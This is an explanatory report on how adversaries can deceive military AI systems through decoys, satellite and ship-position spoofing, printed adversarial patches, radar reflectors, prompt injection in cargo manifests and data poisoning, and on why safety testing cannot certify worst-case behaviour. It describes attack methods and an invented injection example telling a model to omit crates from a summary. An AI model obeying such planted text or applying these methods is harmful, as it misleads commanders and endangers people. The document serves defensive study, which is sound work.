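# Enemy deception of military AI systems and the limits of safety testing

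## What changes when an enemy chooses what a military AI system sees?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images, merge readings from many sensors into one map, summarise reports and propose courses of action. Before a force relies on such a system, testers run it on sample inputs and count how often the output is right. A state may use those counts to back a promise to its commanders, its allies or the public about how the system will behave in service. In war, an enemy supplies part of the input. It can broadcast false signals, put out dummy vehicles, repaint a ship or leave forged papers for the other side to find.

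Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German reconnaissance took them for an invasion force. Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Harvard policy paper, uses the episode to explain a weakness of present-day AI. A trained model matches patterns, as the German analysts did with their aerial photographs, and an enemy can supply patterns that mislead it.

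### The systems concerned

The United States military's Maven Smart System runs image-recognition models over live satellite and drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, the models label potential targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the operator's screen. The operator can pick one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified to Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury. That figure covers everything the two platforms supported, not just what the image models found on their own.

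Other systems combine radar, sonar, aerial surveillance and allied reports into a "common operating picture", a shared map of who is where. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) outlines a version for a naval task group in which the software also chooses which ship or aircraft to query next when the map has gaps.

Language models handle the paperwork. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announces a tool that all three million of the department's personnel can use to build assistants that turn source material into memos and after-action reports. Agents go further. An agent is software in which a model picks its own next step, calls tools such as databases or sensors, and uses each result in the following step. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues say its agents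 are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

In all of these, the model is only one component. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "model" only for the parameters that training produces, and "system" for the model together with the sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware around it. An enemy can target any of these components.

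### An invented example, and the ways into it

From here on, this report uses one example, and everything in it, including the numbers, is invented. A navy enforces an arms embargo in a busy strait and cannot board every ship. Its maritime watch system reads radar, drone video, cargo documents and the positions that merchant ships broadcast by radio. The system recommends which ships to board, and an officer decides.

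A smuggler, or a hostile state behind the smuggler, can reach each of the inputs without touching the navy's network:

- Radar. A small boat rigged to return the echo of a freighter is a decoy, meaning an object or emitter made to be taken for a real target or threat.
- Position broadcasts. A crew can transmit a position many miles from its own. This is spoofing: sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a real one.
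- Drone video. A pattern painted on a deck may lead the image model to label a weapons crate as fishing gear. An input built to make a trained model give a wrong output is an adversarial input.
- Cargo documents. A forged manifest misinforms any reader, human or machine. A manifest can also carry text that the language model follows as if it were an instruction, for example to leave a container out of its summary. The name for this is prompt injection.

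Data poisoning is a slower method that corrupts the data a model is trained on or later looks up. If the navy retrains its system every few months on recorded traffic, a hostile state can send empty ships through the strait on odd routes until the system classifies those routes as normal.

Comiter stresses that attacks on inputs need no hacking and sometimes no computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, agrees that an adversary can still use camouflage, concealment and deception even where cyber defences are strong. It also cautions that ordinary software and network weaknesses often matter more than AI-specific ones, because an intruder who can change the output directly doesn't need a decoy.

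Input checks help less than one might expect. The navy can verify that a manifest has the right format and a plausible tonnage. But retrieved text can act as both data and instruction for a language model, and Richard and colleagues conclude that checks on syntax, type or range do not establish that the text is safe. An agent is harder still to test because it selects its sources while running, and some of what it will read does not yet exist when the test is designed.

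### Weather, faults and opponents

Conditions in war differ from test conditions because of natural change, random faults and deliberate choices by an opponent who benefits when the system fails.

Natural change includes weather, terrain, seasons and gradual changes in everyday activity. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts it into three statistical types, which the strait can illustrate. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the task stays the same, as when winter haze replaces summer sun. In label shift, the base rates change, as when smuggling becomes more common but smugglers look the same as before. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as when a new trade agreement makes a formerly suspicious cargo lawful. The paper treats adversarial shift separately because the change is designed by an agent who wants the system to err.

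Testers have reasonable ways to check how a system handles natural change and random faults, such as a cracked lens, a failing radar module or a software update that slightly alters the images. They can measure performance on data held back from training, run trials in rain, and disconnect a sensor to see what happens. The National Academies expect operational trials to reveal environmental effects that degrade performance, after which developers can retrain the model.

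Unlike the weather, an opponent responds to the testing itself. Fog forms over the strait whether or not anyone has tested the cameras in it. If the navy finds that haze hides small boats and corrects the fault, the haze does not get thicker as a result.

Suppose the navy tests its system on 400 recorded voyages that carried weapons, all made before the system existed. The system flags 380 of them, a detection rate of 95 per cent. The 20 it misses are the only ones made in low wooden boats with covered decks. The 95 per cent figure is correct, but when the smugglers move their whole trade to boats of that type, the rate falls towards zero, even though the software is unchanged and the sea is as calm as before. The smugglers can make this shift without reading the test report, because only the crews that get through make the trip again.

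This is a mild case because the enemy only chooses among existing boats, without using false signals or adversarial input. An enemy can also make new inputs. Comiter notes that an attacker can create endless artificial variations, while the data used to build a model is finite.

Civilian test methods mostly address natural and traffic hazards. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a tool that searches simulated road scenes for situations where an automatic emergency brake fails. The same method could find failures under spoofing or jamming (drowning a signal in noise), but the paper lists these hostile conditions among the next steps.

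The line between the natural and the deliberate is not always clear. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder, which could be an attack or something the designers should have expected. A fishing crew in the strait that switches off its broadcast to keep a good spot secret produces the same gap in the data as a smuggler. The two differ in whether they will change their behaviour once the navy learns to cope with it.

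### A certificate and its four parts

A certificate, as the word is used here, is a state's formal statement, based on tests, that a system will behave in a stated way under stated conditions. Written out, it is a sentence with four parts: this system, under these conditions, does this, with this probability. For the strait it might read:

> Version 1 of the watch system has a 95 per cent probability of flagging a ship carrying weapons. This figure applies in the strait, by day or night, in winds up to force 6, when all sensors are working.

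The evidence behind the sentence comes from a benign test, in which nobody has chosen inputs to make the system fail. The navy may add a red team, made up of people or programs on its own side that attack the system to find its failures.

The enemy doesn't control the wind. "All sensors working" depends on maintenance, luck and whether anyone jams them. "In the strait" covers everything else: which boats sail, what they look like from above, what positions they broadcast and what their papers contain. The enemy decides much of that after the navy has signed off.

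A little notation makes the consequence exact. Let *B* be the promised behaviour, *n* the weather, ordinary traffic and faults, and *e* the enemy's conduct, chosen from the set *A* of everything it is able to do. During the test this conduct had some fixed value *e*₀. The test then estimates

*p*(test) = average over *n* of P(*B* | *n*, *e*₀).

An enemy who picks the most damaging conduct brings the probability down to

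*p*(war) = minimum over *e* in *A* of [average over *n* of P(*B* | *n*, *e*)].

Since the enemy could always carry on as before, *e*₀ belongs to *A*, and *p*(war) cannot be higher than *p*(test). The test cannot show how much lower it is, because nobody ran the system at the other values of *e*. The minimum is a worst case. A real enemy has limited knowledge and money and will often choose badly, so the true figure is at or above the minimum, but the certificate does not show how far above.

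The navy could make the sentence true by adding "provided that nobody tries to deceive the system", but it would then be of little use in a war. It could instead add "whatever the enemy does", but a test without deception does not support that claim. US policy leans towards the second wording. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, calls for evaluation in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action", as quoted in a National Academies chapter. The chapter also finds that defences built against known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

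Richard and colleagues reach a related conclusion by examining test practice. Justified confidence needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the test article, conditions, sampled points and measures match reality. They reviewed 240 documented practices, mostly from US, British and NATO sources, and judge that the connecting argument is the weak point for agents. They reasoned from public documents and ran no experiments, and classified programmes may do better. They also point out that an agent that stores what it has read is no longer quite the article that the navy tested, even if its version number stays the same. A planted document that enters its memory on Monday can still affect its recommendations on Friday.

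### Any error, or one particular error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system makes any mistake. For example, when a warship releases decoys against an incoming missile, the crew needs the missile to miss but does not care where it goes.

A targeted attack produces a particular wrong output chosen by the attacker. For example, an enemy might make a civilian ferry look like a missile boat to its opponent's sensors, so that the opponent sinks the ferry and suffers the political damage. An error that made the opponent miss or hit a rock would not achieve this.

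Every successful targeted attack causes an error, so it also counts as an untargeted success, but not every untargeted success is a targeted one. For the same set of attempts, the untargeted success rate is therefore at least as high as the targeted rate. Readers of test results need to know which rate is reported, because a system with a low targeted rate may still fail constantly, and a high untargeted rate does not show that an attacker can choose which error the system makes.

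For a single ship in the strait the distinction disappears, because the watch system can only say board or let pass, and only one of those is wrong. The distinction matters again across a whole day's traffic. A smuggler may be content with any boarding list that omits his boat, whereas a hostile state may want the navy to board one particular neutral tanker and cause a diplomatic quarrel. Comiter names a further aim, to destroy trust in the system by causing enough false alarms that its operators switch it off.

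### How much the attacker has to know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who also knows the defences and changes the attack until it works is called adaptive.

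An enemy can gain white-box knowledge outside the laboratory by capturing hardware that contains the model. Drones crash and troops abandon equipment, and Comiter expects more of this hardware to carry its model on board because battlefield links lack the bandwidth to send everything to a distant data centre.

Black-box attackers learn to fool a system by trying inputs and observing the results. Recent methods against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. In the strait, each query is slow and expensive because the smuggler has to send a harmless boat and wait to see whether the navy boards it, so a thousand would take a long time. The result also doesn't clearly reveal the AI's output, because the decision to board depends partly on an officer's judgement.

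An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model may still be able to fool it through transfer, in which an attack built on one model succeeds against another. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, uses full white-box knowledge of it to develop an attack, and tries that attack on the real target. According to NIST, one explanation for why this can work is that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between their categories.

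How practical these attacks are against a defended military system remains in dispute. The National Academies judged in 2023 that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model were unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems, but conceded that transfer might let them succeed anyway. Evidence from civilian fraud suggests that attackers may need less technical skill than the mathematics implies. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures rather than using optimisation methods.

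## How can an enemy deceive sensors and the AI that reads them?

Physical deception takes effect before any AI model runs. An enemy changes the radio waves, light, heat or sound that reach a sensor, the sensor converts them into data, and the model processes data that describe something false. The sensor and the model may both be working as intended. A dummy tank also fools human observers, but a pattern designed to cause errors in an image model may look to them like just a colourful sticker.

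### False positions from satellites and ships

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long a time-stamped radio signal takes to arrive. Signals from four satellites are enough to calculate its position and the exact time. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint at ground level and a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals with the wrong timing, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that looks as precise as a true one. Armed forces encrypt their own satellite signals to prevent forgery, but an enemy can still pick up the genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which also shifts the calculated position.

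A false position can cause a mistake even when the image model is right. Suppose a drone films a boat full of weapons and the model labels it correctly. If the drone's navigation receiver is off by ten miles, the label appears on the map ten miles from the boat, and the boarding party searches a fishing boat instead. A test of the image model alone would count this as a success.

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system for avoiding collisions. The messages carry no proof of origin, so someone ashore can transmit in the name of a ship that is elsewhere or does not exist. False satellite navigation signals can also mislead an honest crew, whose ship then broadcasts the wrong position. Software that treats a false position as a sign of guilt would wrongly flag that crew.

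In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H I Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa at the time. In June 2025, during widespread interference with satellite navigation around the Strait of Hormuz, tracking data placed the tanker Front Eagle on land in Iran. Days later it collided with another tanker, the Adalynn. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement, so the case is weak evidence that false positions cause collisions.

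A simple software rule can reject a ship that appears on land. A false track that follows a normal shipping lane at a normal speed breaks no such rule, and a model trained to recognize ordinary traffic will classify it as ordinary. Only another source, such as radar or a camera, can then reveal the error.

### Radar decoys and the drones over Ukraine

A radar transmits pulses and measures the echoes. Engineers express an echo's strength as a radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. An object's shape and material affect its cross-section as much as its size does, so a small foam aircraft can return as strong an echo as a larger one if it carries the right reflector.

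One such reflector is the Luneburg lens, a ball whose material slows radio waves more at the centre than at the surface. Waves from a distant radar converge on a point at the far side of the ball. A metal cap there reflects them, and on the way out the ball bends them back into a beam aimed at the radar. A plain metal ball scatters most of the energy elsewhere. For radius *R* and radar wavelength *λ*, the textbook values are

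σ(lens) = 4π³*R*⁴/*λ*² and σ(metal ball) = π*R*²,

so the lens returns (2π*R*/*λ*)² times as much. With a radius of 10 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, which are illustrative values and not those of any drone, the ball has a cross-section of about 0.03 square metres and the lens about 14. That is some 440 times more.

Russia has used this effect since 2024. An essay in War on the Rocks, by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens that makes them look like the Shahed on radar, a long-range attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran. An operator or classifier that relies on the strength of the echo could reasonably treat either one as an attack drone.

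According to the essay, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. At $500,000 a missile, the defender spends at least 50 times what the decoy cost. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500 and shifts the cost advantage to the defender. The essay also cites a media estimate that half the drones in these attacks were decoys, but it doesn't name the outlet or give the period, so the share is only a rough indication.

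Decoys also use up the defender's capacity. Suppose 50 armed drones approach a defender with 60 interceptors that never miss, and the defender stops them all. If 50 decoys join the attack and the defender can't tell them from the armed drones, the 60 interceptors hit 30 armed drones on average and 20 get through.

Decoys and attack drones have become harder to tell apart, and the distinction itself is less clear, because some decoys now carry weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, has examined the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* gives it a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead. Mukhina (2026), in *HUR*, adds that it has anti-jam antennas and a camera that watches for interceptors. *P1-SUN interceptors shoot down "Gerberas" carrying FPV drones on board* describes other Gerberas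 that carry small attack drones on their backs. *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays the Kyiv Post, mentions Gerberas fitted with explosive charges and flights to locate air-defence positions.

A classifier trained when most Gerberas were empty could therefore identify the type correctly and still lead its operators to ignore an armed drone. The number of drones makes it tempting to judge the threat by type alone. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 8,700 Russian drones in October 2026, about 280 a day, according to the Kyiv Independent.

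Ukraine uses decoys too. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*, a second-hand account of a CNN broadcast, quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying his forces have sent hundreds. The article also reports that some have jet engines and resemble missiles on radar. It gives little detail, and independent checks of such claims are rare.

Wreckage and film confirm that the drones exist and that defenders shoot at them, but not how military software labels them. The essay in War on the Rocks calls the effect of decoys on automated classifiers a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot observe the classifiers' output. The Ukrainian P1-SUN interceptor uses AI to highlight targets on its operator's screen. Published film shows it destroying Gerberas, but not how often the software marks the wrong object or overlooks a target.

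### Heat, shape and radio traffic

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which warm surfaces emit more strongly than cool ones. A tank with a running engine shows bright areas in typical places, so a convincing dummy needs heat in the same places. An image model that uses an ordinary camera may label the dummy as a tank from its shape and colour alone.

The cost of dummies is harder to justify on the ground than in the air. According to War on the Rocks, a high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000. That can pay off against a Javelin anti-tank missile, which cost the Pentagon about $217,000 in 2021. But small attack drones now cost about $400 before the sensor and explosive, so the dummy may cost 25 to 250 times as much as the airframe that hits it. The dummy can still be worth the money if it saves a real tank or opens a route for an advance. The article favours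 cheap, disposable devices that imitate heat and radio emissions, but finds no documentation of any in use at the price of these drones.

His own best evidence is about deceiving people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear who held it. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check, which revealed that they held the trench. That an automated system would have reacted the same way is conjecture.

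Interest in such methods extends beyond Ukraine. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the US Army's new concept of operations.

### Printed patterns and the RAND experiments

The most detailed public study of whether specially designed patterns would work in war is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND. The researchers imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They asked whether the enemy could hide it by attacking the AI that reads each sensor.

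The first target was a small image classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories and was right 73 per cent of the time on clean images. The attacker calculated which slight changes to the pixels would increase the model's error most. When the attacker lacked some information about the model, they had to calculate the changes on a substitute model and rely on them also working against the target.

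| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and design, but not the trained parameters | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Blind guessing would score 10 per cent, since the ten categories were equally common. Keeping the model completely secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers also blurred the pictures used to train the substitute model for the black-box attack, the target's accuracy rose by two more points, to 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that the picture collection is very uniform, which may have made the substitute unusually similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel digitally, which an enemy without access to the computer cannot do to a drone's camera.

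They therefore tried printed patches. A drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through foliage and open desert, with and without patches on the vehicle and beside its route. The attacker had full knowledge of all three object detectors under test. The patches cut detection almost to zero in digital trials, but in flight they worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet, for example, the software split the Jeep into two objects. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

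Zhang and colleagues infer from this that a patch meant for distant surveillance aircraft might have to be the size of a football field, which would limit the method to targets that hardly move. The enemy also cannot choose the camera's angle or zoom. These are good reasons to doubt that a painted pattern will reliably hide a truck.

The test had weaknesses. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the unpatched Jeep as a building. The 100-foot limit also applies only to the camera and patches tested. As a drone climbs, each pixel covers more ground, and details smaller than a pixel blend into an average colour. A camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would preserve the same detail up to about 200 feet. A sharper camera helps the detector find the vehicle, but it also captures more of the patches' pattern.

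### Physical tests since 2022

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report an effect above RAND's limit. Cameras looked down on three cars from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). Printed patches on or around the cars reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal value. The attacker knew everything about the single detector tested, a widely used older design. The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the article. The software can also still detect a car at reduced confidence if the confidence stays above its threshold for reporting a detection.

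In their digital trials, optimised patches on the roof cut the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, from 56 per cent to 6 per cent. A random patch cut it to 20 per cent, so most of the drop came from having any patch on the roof rather than from the optimised design.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns limited to colours that a particular printer could produce and panels that would fit on a vehicle. In simulation, the patterns' success rate against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. RAND's patches failed at a similar distance. The camera looked almost straight down in these cases, and success also fell as the view became more slanted.

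Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decals and photographed them on two die-cast model vehicles at distances that reproduced the simulated heights. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range succeeded. With 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate is below about 13 per cent, which is consistent with the 12 per cent they had expected from simulation. They therefore say that they detected no effect, but do not claim to have shown that none exists.

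Some other recent papers report higher success under easier conditions. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for a camouflaged model car at 1:18 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 per cent, but with 18-centimetre printed cars placed in front of projected photographs. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used cars at 1:24 scale.

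Scale models are a reasonable way to study geometry, since a 1:18 car seen from 2 metres fills as much of the picture as a real one seen from 36. But they leave out haze, mud, vibration and a long path through the air. *VFACamou* (2026) comes closer to field conditions because it used a drone to film a person outdoors in patterned clothing. It reports that the pattern remained effective as pose, angle and distance changed.

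The later work does not overturn RAND's main finding about height, but it suggests that 100 feet is a poor general limit. Small drones often fly low enough for a printed pattern to affect detection. None of these tests used a military detector, and the public record does not show whether any army has hidden a vehicle in combat with such a pattern.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect pattern would not hide a moving vehicle for long. In video at 30 frames a second, a pattern that hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds on average. Tracking software could join these detections into a path. They note that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

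Successive frames of a car with a pattern on its roof are almost the same picture. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. What counts is the number of independent views, *m*, and the chance that the vehicle escapes detection throughout is

P(no detection) = 0.99^*m*.

One minute of video has 1,800 frames. If all are independent, the chance that the vehicle goes undetected for the whole minute is about one in 70 million. If the view changes enough to count as new only every ten seconds, *m* is 6 and the chance is 94 per cent. In both cases the software detects the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames over the long run, but in the second case those frames come in clusters with long gaps between them.

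The true number of independent views is between these extremes. A vehicle can interrupt the pattern's effect by turning, passing under trees or changing its distance from the drone. RAND did not measure how long the effect lasts without interruption, so the 3.3-second figure is a calculation.

The same problem affects experiments that find no effect. Shrestha and colleagues took their 21 photographs from seven poses, and one of their analyses treated only the poses as independent. Their 13 per cent limit, however, counts all 21 photographs as independent trials. With seven trials, the same formula gives a limit of about 35 per cent.

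### Reflectors and noise

Synthetic aperture radar, a form of imaging radar, combines many echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a picture. It works at night and through cloud. Metal objects with right angles appear as bright spots. A corner reflector uses this effect with three plates at right angles to one another, which send a radar wave back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues note that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure what lies next to it.

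The researchers tested the idea by computer. They trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, then added a simulated reflection to the centre of each vehicle. Mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds and identifies vehicles, fell from 57 per cent to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. When the researchers retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 per cent.

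The researchers conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because the bright spot attracts attention and may prompt the other side to send a camera. The recovery to 56 per cent may not carry over to the field, because the researchers knew what the deception was and retrained the detector on simulated examples of the same kind. A force in the field would first have to notice that its detector was missing vehicles. The study did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle completely, or transmitters that add false objects to the radar picture and can also fool human analysts.

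A reflector that is a poor place to hide can still work as a decoy. In the invented strait, the radar model would detect the reflector's bright spot, as it was trained to do, and the navy would send a patrol boat. The smuggler could be somewhere else by the time the boat arrived.

The RAND team's sound experiment is the best evidence that crude methods can beat clever ones. A program identified Mandarin speakers from recordings with 82 per cent accuracy. An adversarial change to the sound, too slight for a listener to notice, reduced this to 70 per cent. Added static reduced it to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate, which discards part of the recording, reduced it to 32 per cent. Making the recording quieter reduced it only to 75 per cent.

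The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial method was designed to attack programs that transcribe speech. But it still shows that an enemy may be able to confuse a speaker-identification system without knowing anything about it. The simple tricks are also easier to detect afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining on several sampling rates. They mention a newer adversarial method that fooled systems in 70 to 100 per cent of trials when played through the air, though such trials usually took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

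### Cheaper tricks mean more to test

Zhang and colleagues conclude overall that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Older techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories agree in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but they cite the same study, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

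The RAND judgement is sound for hiding a vehicle from high-flying surveillance. An army with limited money would do better to park under trees than to paint a football field. But the judgement is narrower than its wording suggests, because the study covered only false negatives, in which the AI misses something real. Because of limited time and resources, and at the sponsor's preference, it left false positives, which decoys are meant to cause, for later work, so it does not cover the drones over Ukraine.

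Zhang and colleagues recognised that false alarms from decoys would tie up the people who check detections, but noted that the force can use each decoy it identifies to retrain the AI. Retraining helps less if the enemy sometimes puts warheads in the decoys. Combining several sensors also makes deception harder, because a printed pattern does not affect radar.

The finding that older tricks work better is not reassuring for a state that wants to certify its system. Removing one impractical attack from *A*, the set of things the enemy can do, raises the worst-case figure *p*(war) only if every remaining attack does less damage. If a printed pattern fails at 300 feet but a tarpaulin works, *p*(war) stays low.

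The ordinary methods are also harder to list. A tester can describe a class of adversarial patterns mathematically and search it by computer, but no similar formula covers tarpaulins, dummy boats, borrowed identities and well-timed radio silence. Suppose a boat in the strait can present each of five features (its broadcast, radar echo, heat, deck and radio traffic) in only four ways. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, not counting changes in the weather or a second boat. A crew can try any of them without knowing how the navy's model works.

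## How can planted documents and data mislead military language models?

A smuggler who wants to mislead a language model needs only text that the model will read, not a reflector or transmitter. For example, a freighter in the invented strait might be carrying twelve crates of rifles.

In a prompt injection, an enemy plants an instruction in text that the model will read. For example, an instruction planted in a cargo manifest can make the model leave crates out of its summary, even if every statement about the cargo in the manifest is true.

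False content can mislead a model even if the model follows only the navy's instructions. If a manifest lists rifles as pump parts, the model will summarise the page accurately and report pump parts.

Data poisoning changes the model's training data or the material it looks up, such as web pages about the cargo's owner, but not the manifest itself.

A planted web page can combine these methods by including both a lie and an instruction. A filter can look for an injected instruction because it doesn't belong in the text, but false content in a manifest shows up only when someone compares it with the crates. If the poisoned data is in an archive or a training set, an officer can check the manifest line by line and find nothing wrong. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, contrasts poisoning with propaganda and deepfakes, which depend on people looking at them. The user of a poisoned system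 may never see the original manipulation, only its effect on an answer.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. Many websites use a command language called SQL to pass what visitors type to a database. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type instructions that the database carries out. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database never executes the text.

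Language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. If the navy's instruction consists of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and the manifest of tokens *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, the model calculates

P(next token | *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ).

The model processes the instruction and the manifest together, as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the manifest and train the model to disregard orders between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those orders, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so, because the markers are also tokens and training only shifts probabilities.

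In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection, an attack on databases. Developers try to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritize genuine ones, or mark which text is data. In his view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

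David C prefers to call the model a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker controlled the model's tools directly. In the strait, a planted manifest could make a model that only writes summaries leave out a crate. If the model can also redirect drones, the manifest could make it send the drone away from the ship. Fixed rules outside the model can limit that damage. Where the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

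Six cyber-security agencies from the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. As quoted by the AI company TinyFish, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and evaluation methods mature. Until then, they advise putting risk containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. This advice covers unexpected behaviour from any cause. The word "until" leaves room for a future solution, but David C doubts there will be one for prompt injection. TinyFish concludes that present evaluation methods cannot certify agents as safe, which goes beyond the sentence it quotes.

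The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, though the consequences may be greater. This fits the confused deputy, which is an old type of flaw, but it fits less well with the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection. A navy can fix the database flaw in its software and then test the fix, but it can only reduce how often prompt injection succeeds and how much harm it does.

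Researchers have shown that planted content can mislead civilian AI products. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment in which a planted instruction made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another attack that took over a smart-home system. These demonstrations matter to armed forces because the Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. The demonstrations do not show how often such attacks would work against a military system with its own restrictions.

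### A cargo list with nothing wrong in it

Suppose the smuggler copies an honest pump dealer's manifest, changing only the ship's name, the date and the weights, and gives the true weights. The layout is correct, the tariff code is the one for pump parts, the port exists, and the total weight matches how low the ship sits in the water. None of the text is addressed to the software. The only false claim is that the crates contain pump parts, and nothing on the page shows that it is false.

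A filter for malicious text therefore has nothing to detect. Let *F* be any filter that examines only the text. If smugglers' manifests have the same range of wording and figures as honest ones, in the same proportions, then

P(*F* flags the manifest | smuggler) = P(*F* flags the manifest | honest trader).

This is true however capable the filter is, because the forged and honest manifests are statistically identical. If 10 of 1,000 manifests come from smugglers and the filter flags 2 per cent of the honest ones, it will also flag 2 per cent of the forgeries. The navy will board 20 ships per batch of 1,000 and find, on average, one smuggler in every five batches. It would do as well by choosing the 20 ships at random. A stricter filter catches more smugglers only by stopping honest ships at the same higher rate.

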